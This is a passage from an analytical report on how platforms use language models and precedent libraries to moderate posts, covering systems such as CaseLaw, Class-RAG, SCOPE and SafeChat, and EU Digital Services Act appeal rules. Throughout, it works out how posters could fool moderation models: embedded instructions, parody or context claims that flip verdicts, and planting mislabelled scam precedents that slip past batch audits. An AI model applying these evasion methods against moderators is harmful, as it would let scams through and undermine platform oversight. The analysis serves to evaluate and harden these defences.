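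verdict = the label with the largest n(ℓ), or, if labels tie, the tied label with the largest m(ℓ).

A person decides any case that is still tied, though the researchers saw no ties with the full library. Thresholds vary because some precedents are offensive only by implication, and a loose resemblance to one of those is weak evidence that a new post is offensive. The researchers set each threshold by checking how many violations it caught and how many safe posts it wrongly flagged in a separate set of labelled posts.

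For a small invented example, take a platform that restricts posts setting men and women against each other. A user complains that her former boyfriend lied about his debts, and the search returns five precedents instead of 16:

| Precedent | Similarity | Threshold | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complaint about one ex-boyfriend's lies | 0.91 | 0.85 | Mid-risk |
| B: complaint about one husband that ends by blaming husbands in general | 0.88 | 0.84 | Mid-risk |
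| C: claim that all men lie about money | 0.86 | 0.90 | High-risk |
| D: advice on lending money to a partner | 0.84 | 0.80 | Safe |
| E: sad post about a breakup | 0.79 | 0.82 | Safe |

Only A, B and D reach their thresholds, so the verdict is mid-risk by two votes to one. The platform then adds an exception for factual accounts of a single person. Moderators relabel A as safe but keep B's label, because B generalises. The same post is now judged safe by two votes to one, though nobody has edited a prompt or retrained a model. If D had not been in the library, A and B would have tied, and A's higher similarity would have decided the case.

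Finding the precedents to relabel is the laborious part. When Xiaohongshu changes a rule, moderators search the library by keyword and by similarity to sample posts, then inspect the results. They can miss some precedents, which then continue to move decisions toward the old policy.

### A policy change that affected one post in five

Lu, Li and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 public Xiaohongshu posts about relations between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had labelled safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk. They used 40,000 posts for training and the library, 5,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for testing. They then introduced four exceptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The exceptions covered non-hostile emotion (such as regret over a lost relationship), constructive views, legal or safety education that doesn't refer to real events, and factual discussion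 of one individual.

The table gives precision and recall, each averaged over the four labels:

| System | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Language model with examples from a frozen library | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Language model with policy information, no examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

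Class-RAG, an older system from Meta, resembles CaseLaw most closely. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built it to screen requests to generative AI systems. It retrieves the two most similar safe cases and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library, then places all four, with short explanations, in the prompt of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, which gives the verdict. Its operator can also change its behaviour within minutes to hours by editing the library.

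CaseLaw's score barely dropped after the policy change, while Class-RAG's fell by about 13 points. But the comparison is fair only if both systems received the new labels. The researchers updated CaseLaw's library and deliberately left the library of the system with frozen examples unchanged. They did not report whether they updated Class-RAG's library or retrained the fine-tuned model.

A rough calculation shows what to expect from a system that nobody updates. Suppose it labels a share a of posts correctly, and a change then affects a fifth of all labels. It keeps its correct answers on the other four-fifths, and some of its old mistakes may happen to match the new labels, so its new accuracy lies between

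0.8a and 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a).

With average recall standing in for accuracy, the ranges are:

| System | Recall before | Expected without an update | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen examples | 64.9% | 52–59% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 61–66% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 63–67% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 67–70% | 82.8% |

Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model performed as expected for systems without an update. Both are near the top of their expected ranges, but those ranges are probably a little low because the calculation assumes that each system was equally accurate on all posts. The posts whose labels changed were presumably harder than average.

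Class-RAG's result may have another cause. Chen and colleagues swapped the safe and unsafe labels throughout its library and removed the explanations. The model's verdict switched on 99.49% of the safe texts but only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, an account that resembles the alignment inertia in *GMP*. An exception mostly requires a moderator to accept something it used to flag, and Class-RAG follows that kind of update badly, so it might have done poorly even with a fully updated library. Only a test with a confirmed update could separate the two causes.

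The comparison shows at most how the fine-tuned model performs before a platform has had time to retrain it. The results under the original policy are better evidence for CaseLaw, because every system then had labels that matched the test. CaseLaw led Class-RAG by about five points under that policy, and by about the same margin on a five-category test drawn from CoPro, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts.

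The low scores of the model that received only policy information are limited evidence against policy-as-prompt, because they come from a single, fairly small model. These moderators may also have followed habits that no policy document records but that a model can learn from forty thousand labelled cases.

Much of CaseLaw's accuracy comes from its extractor, NoteCap, rather than from voting. In a simpler test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, Lu, Li and colleagues found that precision and recall were between 65% and 69% when they embedded the original text directly, about 73% to 75% with ordinary summaries, and about 85% to 88% with NoteCap's five fields. The extractor has to be trained first, so "training-free" describes only the steps that follow.

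The researchers also did not report how often CaseLaw referred a post to a person. They counted every referral as a miss when calculating recall, so referrals can't have exceeded about 16% of posts, averaged over the labels. On a platform with a million posts a day, a referral rate of 16% instead of 1% would require 150,000 more human decisions each day.

### What an arguing author can still do

Removing the policy from the context works best against claims about the policy. The seller's remark about injuries can't change a rule that no model is reading. An order to approve the advertisement also has no obvious target, because the final step only counts votes and can't follow instructions. The same is true of a claim that compliance staff have already cleared the advertisement.

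But NoteCap is a language model that reads everything the author writes, so the author could embed an instruction to omit the suspicious passages or misstate the topic. Its training on a fixed output format might make it harder to divert than a general-purpose model, but Lu, Li and colleagues report no tests with embedded instructions, false claims or any other attack.

A context claim can enter NoteCap's output even when NoteCap follows its instructions. The core claim is meant to summarise what the author says, and the expression type describes how the author says it. In one of the paper's examples, a woman writes that her partner slapped her and gave her a nosebleed, and she urges others to stay away from violent people. The extracted core claim correctly includes the warning, since her purpose is part of what the post means. For the same reason, a faithful summary of a scam advertisement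 that calls itself a parody might say that the author presents it as a parody.

The effect on the vote could be large. Suppose the woman complaining about her ex-boyfriend's debts had posted before the exception existed, and had added that her post was a lesson in lending money safely. The summary now mentions financial advice. Her post's similarity to A falls from 0.91 to 0.83 and its similarity to B from 0.88 to 0.82, both just below the thresholds. Its similarity to D, the advice on lending, rises to 0.87, and the verdict is safe because D is the only precedent left to vote.

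A single precedent's vote can decide a post in CaseLaw, because the system refers a post to a person only when no precedent qualifies or the vote is tied. Moderation API's commercial casebook, according to its documentation, sends a post for review when there are too few close cases, even if they agree. A minimum number of votes would be easy to add to CaseLaw, but people would have to review more posts.

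The evidence spans offer some protection. NoteCap selects them for their relevance to possible violations and copies them exactly, so the promise to halve electricity bills should remain in the seller's own words, whatever the seller adds. The encoder then receives both the promise and the claim of parody. It is unclear which would affect its output more, since the core claim may well be longer than all the spans together.

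The test's exceptions also depend heavily on the author's word. A discussion of one individual is exempt if it is factual, but NoteCap can't verify whether the ex-boyfriend lied about his debts. An invented story would have the same embedding as a true one and receive the same votes. Precedents can record how moderators treated such posts before, but not whether a new one is true.

When Lu, Li and colleagues ran NoteCap five times on each of 5,000 posts, the five nearest precedents never changed. With GPT-6.1-sol as the extractor, they changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. NoteCap's stability means that a user gains nothing by resubmitting the same post, but also that a user who finds a wording that works can expect it to keep working until somebody changes the library.

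Researchers could use the same measurement to test the effect of arguments. They could add true and false claims about context to posts, then count how often the nearest precedents and the verdict change.

Other extractors would face a similar problem. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video moderation system built on "policy-aware" captions, which come from a model trained to align with the platform's safety guidelines. The system cut missed violations by 42.7% and excessive enforcement by 37.0% compared with what came before. Such a model may be better at noticing which details matter, but a policy change could make its captions out of date. Replacing the vote with rules in code would not help either if the content's author has already influenced the description that the code checks.

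### When the precedents are wrong

In CaseLaw, the labels are the policy, so anyone who can change them can change the verdicts. The system has no safety training that might make it resist a bad label, as Class-RAG's model did in the test with swapped labels. For the same reason, it can adopt a new exception at once.

An outsider can affect the library without having access to it. CaseLaw logs the posts it handles, and Xiaohongshu adds them to the library in batches. Moderators check a sample from each batch before it is added, and at least 95% of the sampled labels must be right. A scam that evades detection is logged as "safe", and if its batch passes, that label can count as a vote for calling the next scam safe.

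Suppose a batch of 1,000 cases includes nine versions of the electricity advertisement, all wrongly labelled safe, and every other label is right. A random sample of 100 will contain about one of the nine, so agreement will be about 99% and the batch will pass the 95% standard. When the seller posts a tenth version, the nine earlier ones may be among its 16 nearest precedents, and if they reach their thresholds they can outvote the other seven. The standard limits the average error rate but does little to prevent errors concentrated in similar cases.

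Lu, Li and colleagues recommend keeping the cases in the library distinct from one another to maintain ordinary accuracy. When near-duplicates made up 75% of the library, F1 averaged over the labels fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. The recommendation would also help against planted cases, because nine versions of one advertisement are easy to recognise as near-duplicates. Setting thresholds before admission might also catch some planted cases, if the posts used to set them include similar scams. Once moderators find a bad precedent, they can correct it immediately, and they can see which decisions it influenced if the platform has kept a record of the votes.

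Class-RAG has a further weakness because it gives its model the text of retrieved cases. If a stored case labelled "safe" contains a persuasive claim of educational purpose, the model receives both the claim and the label whenever a similar post arrives. The same would happen with an instruction embedded in a stored case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be susceptible to prompt injection. They tested it against eight ways of disguising text, such as typing errors and inserted characters, but not against arguments. In CaseLaw, the text of an old case can influence a new verdict only through its embedding and label.

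False precedents might also cause more wrongful removals than wrongful approvals. In the test with swapped labels, Class-RAG's model readily labelled safe texts unsafe to match the false examples, but rarely labelled unsafe texts safe. Someone who got a harmless post wrongly removed, and therefore stored in the library as a violation, could do more damage to later decisions than someone who got a scam approved.

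### Cases in the prompt, in the weights or in an index

Other platforms and researchers use past cases too, but several of these systems still have a language model read the post and give the verdict:

| System | Where the past cases are | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG | Four in the prompt | A language model |
| Bluesky benchmark, with examples | About 100 in the prompt | A language model |
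| Kuaishou's KuaiMod | In the model's weights, through training | A language model |
| TikTok's livestream system | In a search index | Scores and thresholds |
| CaseLaw | In a search index | A vote |

Besides testing written policies on Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues gave models examples of the platform's earlier decisions, ten for each label, along with ten safe posts. At best, the examples worked about as well as the written policy. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy. The model had to process all the examples, images included, for every new post, which roughly tripled the cost with the commercial models and made the open-weight Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

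Examples also changed the kind of errors some models made. Gemma 4's recall on the random posts rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. GPT-5.6's recall also rose and its precision fell.

Models performed best when their examples were prototypical cases, the ones closest to the average for their label. Performance dropped sharply when Majumdar and colleagues instead chose the cases most similar to the post under review, and models wrongly flagged many more posts, particularly as rude. This result may not apply to CaseLaw, which also depends on the most similar cases, because of where the examples came from. The similar cases were all posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the safe examples came from a separate collection of organisations' posts. Giving a model dozens of violations that resemble a post, and no safe post that resembles it, may lead it to flag the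 post. Class-RAG and CaseLaw can both retrieve safe cases that look much like the new post.

Bluesky's decisions were also imperfect precedents. The researchers judged only 83.7% of a sample of moderated posts to be unsafe, so about one label in six was wrong by their standard. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), an earlier study of precedents for people and language models, found support for retrieving more cases and making the selected ones binding. Binding precedents make decisions more consistent, but they also make errors in the old decisions matter more.

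The model that decides still reads the poster's argument, whether its prompt contains written rules or examples. Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) observe in *CARO* that even models trained to reason often misjudge ambiguous posts because of misleading "decision shortcuts" in the context. They train a model to reason by analogy instead, which might make it less likely to rely on a label such as "satire", although it still reads the label.

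Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, describes its system in the language of common law, but the system doesn't look up precedents when it judges a video. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM as Policy*, train a model on labelled videos and written explanations of the labels, then update it daily after deployment with a few hundred new cases on which the model and the users disagreed. These cases change the model's weights, so if moderators discover a bad one, relabelling it isn't enough. The model also needs further training.

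The Kuaishou model first describes the video, then examines the title, on-screen text and speech, and checks whether it can already decide. If it can't, it considers viewers' comments. An uploader's claims about context and strangers' remarks can therefore enter the reasoning directly. A group that wants a video removed could fill the comments with accusations, or the uploader's friends could fill them with assurances that everyone knows it is a joke. Lu, Zhang and colleagues did not test either tactic. Both resemble the experiment with false reviewers' notes, except that commenters have less authority than reviewers and anyone can comment.

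The model correctly classified 92.4% of 1,000 test videos as violating or acceptable, compared with 76.2% for GPT-4o, but the test was probably easier than real moderation. The acceptable videos came from a queue of high-quality videos that nobody had reported and almost nobody had disliked. The violating ones had many reports, many dislikes or mostly negative comments, and the model could read the comments. The researchers also kept only videos on which the annotators agreed. Results from the live platform are more convincing. When Kuaishou used the model to judge videos that users had reported more than five times, the rate of user reports fell by 24% in one of its services and 19% in another.

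TikTok's system for livestreams gives an author the least opportunity to argue. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it cuts each stream into 20-second clips and checks every clip in two ways. A fixed classifier looks for known kinds of violation, such as unauthorised broadcasts of sports events and films. The system also searches an index of past violations for similar clips, and a small model compares the pictures and transcribed speech of the new clip with those of each clip it finds. Software then looks for a run of matches in the same order as in an earlier stream, since one matching clip may be a coincidence.

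A large model helped to train these small ones but is not used for live decisions because it would cost too much to run. No language model's prompt contains a policy or past case. If a streamer announces that he has the rights to a football match, his words can change the transcript and therefore the similarity score, but no model is used to assess whether the claim is true or what would follow if it were.

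The system is still not especially accurate. At a setting where 80% of flagged clips are violations, the classifier finds 67% of all violations. Comparison with past cases finds 76% according to the paper's abstract, but 66% according to its results. TikTok acts automatically only at a stricter setting, where 90% of flagged clips are violations. At that setting, the classifier finds 47% of violations and the comparison with past cases finds 41%. In a long-running test, the whole system reduced views of unwanted livestreams by 6% to 8%.

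The design suits violations that are mostly copying, because a rebroadcast football match looks much like the original whatever the streamer says about it. But satire and news reporting can look just as much like the material they quote. TikTok's index holds only violations, so it has no precedents for posts that resemble a violation but fall under an exception. Yew and colleagues leave these distinctions to people, who review the less certain matches before TikTok acts and hear any appeals.

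## Can the model report facts while ordinary code applies the rule?

Voting among precedents removes the written rule altogether. A platform can instead keep the rule, write it as ordinary code, and use a language model only to answer questions about the post:

verdict = g(h(post)).

Here h is a model that answers a few narrow questions about a post, such as whether it offers something for sale, and g is a program that turns the answers into a verdict. The model doesn't receive the policy, and g receives only the answers. The post's author can still dispute a fact, because h reads the whole post, but can't argue with the rule.

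### The electricity advertisement in five questions

A policy team might turn the rule on misleading advertisements, with its exemption for criticism and mockery, into five questions:

| | Question | Correct answer for the gadget |
|---|---|---|
| A | Can readers buy the product through the post? | Yes |
| B | Does the post promise a specific result, such as a saving? | Yes |
| C | Does it cite a test by a named independent laboratory? | No |
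| D | Does it claim a discount from an earlier price? | Yes |
| E | Does it reproduce someone else's advertisement to criticise or mock it? | No |

The program also looks up one fact, R: whether the platform's shop records show that the seller charged the earlier price for at least 30 days. It then applies this rule:

reject if A and not E and ((B and not C) or (D and not R)).

The gadget advertisement fails on both its promise and its discount. The seller's remark that the policy covers only products that injure people has no effect, because none of the questions is about injuries. None is about whether compliance staff have cleared the advertisement either. An honest seller who thought one day at full price was enough can say so in the post, but this doesn't change the result because the 30-day requirement is fixed in the program.

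The parody remark is different because it bears directly on E. If it leads h to answer yes, the program approves the scam. An invented laboratory report could change h's answer to C, but the program would still reject the advertisement because of the discount. An embedded instruction could also tell h which answers to give. A misled model can't create a new exemption, since it can only answer the questions, but a wrong answer to E is enough to get this scam approved.

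The exemption never covers selling the gadget, so the program could drop E, and the parody remark would then not affect the result. But the seller could remove the purchase button and tell readers to search for the gadget by name. To catch that, the platform would have to ask whether the post promotes the product, and a deadpan parody can look a lot like promotion.

### What wrong answers cost

If h gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, all five answers are right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The verdict does better than that, because some errors don't matter. The program rejects the gadget as long as A and E are right and at least one of the two grounds for rejection survives:

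0.97² × [1 − (1 − 0.97²)(1 − 0.97)] ≈ 0.94.

This assumes that errors are random, but a seller who argues chooses which question to attack. If the parody remark cut the accuracy of answer E to 80%, the program would reject the scam only 77% of the time, even if the other four answers stayed as accurate as before.

Policies that forbid anything on a long list have a different problem. If a harmless post faces 17 questions and each has an independent 3% chance of a false yes, the chance of at least one false yes is about 40%. The operator can demand more confidence before accepting a yes, but will then miss more violations.

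### LinkedIn's question-answering moderator

*Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind from LinkedIn. The system divided the spam policy into 17 themes, such as cryptocurrency, lotteries and prescription drugs, with a yes-or-no question for each. An additional general question was whether the post promoted or sold regulated goods at all. A post was spam if the answers to the general question and at least one theme question were yes. A language model of BERT's generation processed the post with one question at a time. Because most posts are harmless, the system started with the general question and went on to the other 17 only after a yes, which kept the computation close to that of an ordinary classifier.

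If the platform decides to allow cryptocurrency promotion and ban advertising for prescription drugs, it deletes one question and adds another. To test such a change, the researchers introduced themes that had been absent from training. They set the threshold so that 95% of flagged posts were spam. With new questions but no retraining, the system found 34% of the spam on average, compared with 11% for ordinary classifiers built on the same models. When every theme had appeared in training, the system found 48% and the ordinary classifiers 41%.

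Dividing a rule into questions can leave out part of it, as happened with the hate-speech policy. The policy forbade hatred aimed at a trait such as race or disability. The program checked whether a post contained hateful speech and whether it mentioned such a trait, but not whether the hatred was aimed at the trait. A post that quotes a racist remark to condemn it could therefore meet both conditions. The division still reduced errors on 116 hateful posts that attacked no such trait. The system wrongly flagged 40% of them, compared with 71% for the ordinary classifiers. Mullick and colleagues could have added a question about the target, but answering it would require much of the judgment that the division was supposed to remove.

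### Programs that a language model writes

In newer systems, a language model writes the questions and the rule that combines them. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) turns a policy into yes/no conditions and a logical formula, then evaluates the formula, allowing "unknown" as a third answer. In the usual form of such logic, "no and unknown" is no, but "yes and unknown" is unknown, so a missing fact matters only when it could change the result. When the result is unknown, the system asks the user a follow-up question. A moderation program could send the post to a person instead.

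*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) goes further and optimises the whole program. Claude Opus 4.8 writes narrow questions, exact look-ups and Python code to combine them. A small model answers each question with a label and no reasoning. The code can handle tasks that models do unreliably, such as counting how often a customer has repeated a request. Opus also invents cases where the program probably departs from the policy, then revises the program to handle them.

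The method worked well on four tasks, which included auditing feedback on fitness messages and checking whether a support agent had escalated a complaint correctly. GPT-5.4 nano scored between 38% and 60% with the whole task in its prompt, and between 78% and 87% when running the programs. The verdicts were also steadier: in five repeated runs of one task, two open-weight models running the program changed their answers on 5–7% of cases, while GPT-5.5, reasoning about the whole task at once, changed its answers on 37%. But none of the tasks involved social-media posts, and each had fewer than 400 cases.

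Mazza and Levi aimed for accuracy, not for separating authors from the rule, and the two goals can conflict. Because h doesn't see the policy, each question has to include the definitions and exceptions of the clause it replaces. A seller who can't redefine "misleading" might still persuade the model that a cousin's workshop counts as an "independent laboratory". On the fitness task, with a stronger model answering, the search settled on a single question for the whole policy, which amounts to policy-as-prompt. A platform that wanted to keep authors away from the rule would have to reject such programs, even when they were the most accurate.

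Some requirements are also hard to ask a model about. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check on AI agents that change airline bookings. Code verifies dates and amounts in the airline's records, and a model answers yes/no questions about the conversation, with the policy still in its context. The compiler dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions because the model too often reported a confident violation. The model is no longer asked about those requirements, so a platform that filtered its questions this way would need to know which parts of its policy it had stopped enforcing.

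*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system from Meta researchers that uses a second model in place of code. The first model summarises an advertisement and the web page it leads to, and the second reads only the summaries and the policy. As with CaseLaw's extractor, a faithful summary could repeat a claim of parody to the second model.

Splitting the job by itself only raised the F1 score for legitimate advertisements to 64.9%, from 64.1% for one large model that read everything. Training both models raised it to 79.3%. That training rewarded the summariser when its summary led to the right verdict, so its summaries, like UNIVID's captions, could go out of date when the policy changes. The sample policy also shows that a question can be easy to answer and still miss the harm. Under that policy, an advertisement counts as misleading only if the page it links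 to is about something else, so the advertisement for the electricity gadget would pass if its page made the same false promise.

### Exceptions bring the judgment back

The question about parody is harder than the one about a purchase button, and models' scores on real policies show a similar gap. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke parts of the published rules of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 83% on conditions about what a post contains and 67% on conditions about its purpose or justification. LLaVAGuard, a model built for safety work, scored 84% on the first kind and 36% on the second.

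Models were no better at working out how the conditions fit together, such as which one overrides another. The best model scored 65%, and human experts scored 87%. This is a reason for people to write the program g, or at least check it. That is feasible because they only have to do it when the policy changes. But they can't write code that determines whether a post is satire, so that question is left to h.

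A third answer, "unknown", would help only if models used it well. The best model scored 65% at judging whether a case contained enough information for a decision, while the experts scored 89%. A moderator that guesses when it should answer "unknown" gives the author's account of the post more influence than it should have.

### SafeChat

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, checks every chat message between customers and couriers with a system that keeps the final decision outside the language model. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a post on the company's engineering blog, describes how the system developed. At first, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest and passed 0.2% of messages to a slower, more precise one. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train a small classifier that replaced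 the first two stages.

The precise model scores a message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, and code decides what happens to it by comparing the scores with thresholds. For example, if a customer's abusive message scores at least 4 in two categories, the courier may cancel the order. In *SafeChat*, a conference talk published in August 2026, Pereira advises against asking a model whether a message is safe, because people disagree about what "safe" means. With separate scores, DoorDash can censor a swear word, block an insult and cancel an order after a serious threat, and it can move a threshold without changing the model. After finding that many complaints were about disrespect, the team added a score for it.

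DoorDash later turned the design into a general tool. Teams can choose the models, set the conditions for moving from one step to the next and decide what to do with the result without writing code. They can also run a new workflow on old messages and have people grade the results. Pereira considers about 1,000 examples a good number to grade, because reviewers given more began to answer carelessly.

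The reported effect is large but hard to interpret. Pereira said in the talk that incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly 50%, but the blog post gives the 50% figure only for incidents of low and medium severity. Neither source gives counts or a comparison group, so other changes at DoorDash could have contributed. Still, a substantial fall is plausible because the system blocks many abusive messages before anyone reads them.

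DoorDash also gives no cost in dollars. It saves money by rarely calling the language model, but the blog post and the talk give different figures for how often it does. According to the blog post, the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 of 4 million daily messages for the language model. The talk gives only an upper limit of 10%, which could mean nearly 400,000 messages a day. The classifier answers most messages in under 300 milliseconds, while a message that needs the language model can take three seconds.

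A score leaves more room for argument than a factual question does. Whether a post has a purchase button is hardly debatable, but adding "only joking" to a message might lower its threat score from 4 to 3, and a one-point change can take away the courier's option to cancel. When someone at the talk asked about prompt injection, Pereira said DoorDash had ways of handling it, partly in the software it uses to call outside models, but described no test.

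The other systems that divide the work also have no published test against authors who argue with the moderator. Mazza and Levi call some of their models adversaries, and Ahmed and colleagues generate "adversarial" summaries, but both aim to produce examples that are hard to classify, not remarks that try to persuade. Comparing h's five answers with and without the parody remark would be an easy test and would also show the platform which question to reword.

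### Training a classifier on a model's verdicts

A platform can also keep the policy out of live decisions by having a language model label posts in advance and training a fixed classifier on the labels, as DoorDash did for its first stage. Such a classifier can be quite accurate. Ahmed and colleagues trained a single model to label content directly, using about 120,000 advertisements, mostly labelled by a larger model. Its F1 for legitimate advertisements was 75.3%, 11 points higher than that of the large model with the policy in its prompt.

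Adversaries' arguments can still influence the classifier through its training labels. If the labelling model is misled by remarks claiming that an advertisement is parody, the classifier will learn to accept advertisements that contain them. But the platform has more time to label posts than to moderate them, so it can delete the remarks, label each post several times and have people check a sample before training begins.

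Retraining a classifier after a policy change typically takes weeks, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Some of that time may be avoidable. A version of their two-model system trained on invented misleading advertisements instead of real ones scored 78.2%, close to the full version's 79.3%.

New forms of evasion also require retraining. By the time of the talk, DoorDash's classifier was in its ninth version. The latest retraining dealt with abusive abbreviations, which the classifier had been clearing as safe. The language model might have understood them, but it never received those messages.

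### Facts the author cannot write

The wording of an advertisement can change every input to the program except R, the record of the seller's past prices. Platforms hold many other facts that wording can't change, such as when an account was created and which network address it uses. Discord, a chat service, feeds them to a rules engine called Osprey, whose rules look much like Python. One example rule in Miller and Ayu's *Osprey* rejects an action and labels the account as a spammer when its email address matches a known one. As of December 2025, Osprey processed about 400 million actions a day with 2,288 rules. Staff can put a new rule into effect within minutes, which is much faster than retraining a classifier.

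The rules can also use model output, such as a score for how much a link resembles spam. The documentation of AT Protocol, the technical standard behind Bluesky, mentions fine-tuned language models as another possible source. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, Bluesky uses Osprey too. Code on these platforms can therefore combine a model's output about a post with the platform's existing data about its author.

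Domain records could help with the electricity gadget, because scammers often have new websites to replace blocked ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sellers are scammers, and that 80 of the scammers and 45 of the honest sellers have websites less than a month old. Rejecting every new website would stop most of the scammers, but more than a third of the rejected sellers would be honest. The program could instead send advertisements from new websites to a human reviewer, or require stronger evidence for their claims.

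Scammers can adapt to such rules by buying old accounts or registering websites months in advance, but that takes money and time, which adding a parody remark does not. Code can also read the follower count from a database field and ignore the biography, which the seller writes. Liu and colleagues' published prompt gives the model both as text, so a seller could try to write a biography that looks like more account data.

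## Who hears a justified objection?

Suppose a seller charged full price for a heater on another website for six months, then opened a shop on the platform last week with a genuine discount. The platform's shop records go back only seven days, so a program that requires 30 days at the earlier price rejects the advertisement. The seller has receipts but can't submit them to the program, and nothing the seller writes in the advertisement will change the result. The seller can't correct the factual error because the program is designed to keep advertisers like the electricity scammer from arguing with the rule.

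Somebody outside the program has to hear the objection. The European Union's Digital Services Act sets minimum requirements for that, and it also makes platforms disclose information that a dishonest seller could use.

### What a platform owes the people it moderates

Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a post, withhold payments or suspend an account because of what someone posted. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, these reasons must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied and why the content breaks that rule. The platform must also disclose any use of automated means to find the post or decide the case. The reasons must be specific enough for the user to contest the decision. "Your advertisement broke our rules" would not be specific enough, but "our records show no price older than a week" would tell the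 heater seller which receipts to send.

The Act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A spammer who posts thousands of copies of an advertisement gets no explanation to learn from. But the platform decides when the exception applies, so an honest seller it mistakes for a spammer gets no explanation either.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. When a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay", so a system that ignored what complainants wrote could hardly comply. Platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This requirement covers only complaints, so under these two articles a model can make the first decision alone, as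 long as the platform discloses that it did.

The Act doesn't define supervision. A reviewer who reads the post, the complaint and the evidence before deciding clearly meets the requirement. A reviewer who checks one complaint in a hundred probably doesn't, because the model alone decides the other 99. It is less clear whether a reviewer who approves a model's recommendation every few seconds meets it.

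In January 2026, a member of the European Parliament submitted a written question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), asking the European Commission how it enforces this requirement. The next month, MLex (2026) summarised a written answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, on platforms' reporting and complaint duties. She pointed to actions against Meta and X and said the Commission was monitoring the largest platforms, but no standard for supervision appears in the summary.

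The guidance under discussion in 2026 concerns neighbouring articles. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidelines on trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) describes a draft about trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. The ODS Network, which represents out-of-court dispute bodies, asked for guidance on Article 21. That article lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free or a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

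### A text box and three files

In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why or provide evidence. Meta then offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to let users explain their appeals in a text box and attach up to three files, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports.

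Meta will also let people who report illegal content choose a common category, such as fraud, instead of writing a legal explanation. People appealing a decision, however, will be able to argue more. The text box and attached files will let the heater seller submit the receipts, but if a language model processes the complaint, they also give a dishonest user more places to put false claims or embedded instructions.

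Meta has not made clear who will read this material. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored and documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will review the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press Meta to set deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of its case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content.

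Appeals do change many decisions. Virkkunen (2026) described explanations and appeals as the Digital Services Act's protection against the removal of lawful content. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. People who want a post taken down may have less success. Arimont cites a HateAid study in which 24% of internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025. HateAid tested how platforms respond to reports of illegal content, so its figures cover a much narrower set of complaints than the Commission's.

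A reversal rate doesn't measure how well a platform separates justified appeals from unjustified ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 appeals are justified. A careful reviewer who accepts 80% of the justified appeals and 10% of the others reverses 310 decisions, 240 of them correctly. A reviewer who accepts 31% of appeals at random also reverses 310, but about 93 correctly. To tell the two reviewers apart, the platform would have to judge a sample of the appeals again, with more time and better evidence.

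### Explanations help both kinds of author

Article 14 requires platforms to publish their rules and describe the tools they use to enforce them, including algorithmic decision-making. Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database under Article 24. A scammer can therefore study the explanations other people received as well as their own.

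One reason for this openness is that the heater seller can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was. Published decisions also help outsiders notice when a platform applies a rule inconsistently. Secrecy offers limited protection, because scammers can learn the rules by submitting many advertisements and seeing which ones pass. Most honest people post something once and have no reason to experiment, so hiding the rules may hurt them more than it hurts scammers.

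The argument against giving specific reasons is that each one saves an adversary some of those experiments. Neumann and Turk note that some volunteer moderators may not want to disclose the instructions they give a model, for fear of making circumvention easier. If a platform explains that it removed a video because nothing in it stated an educational purpose, the uploader will probably add such a statement to the next version.

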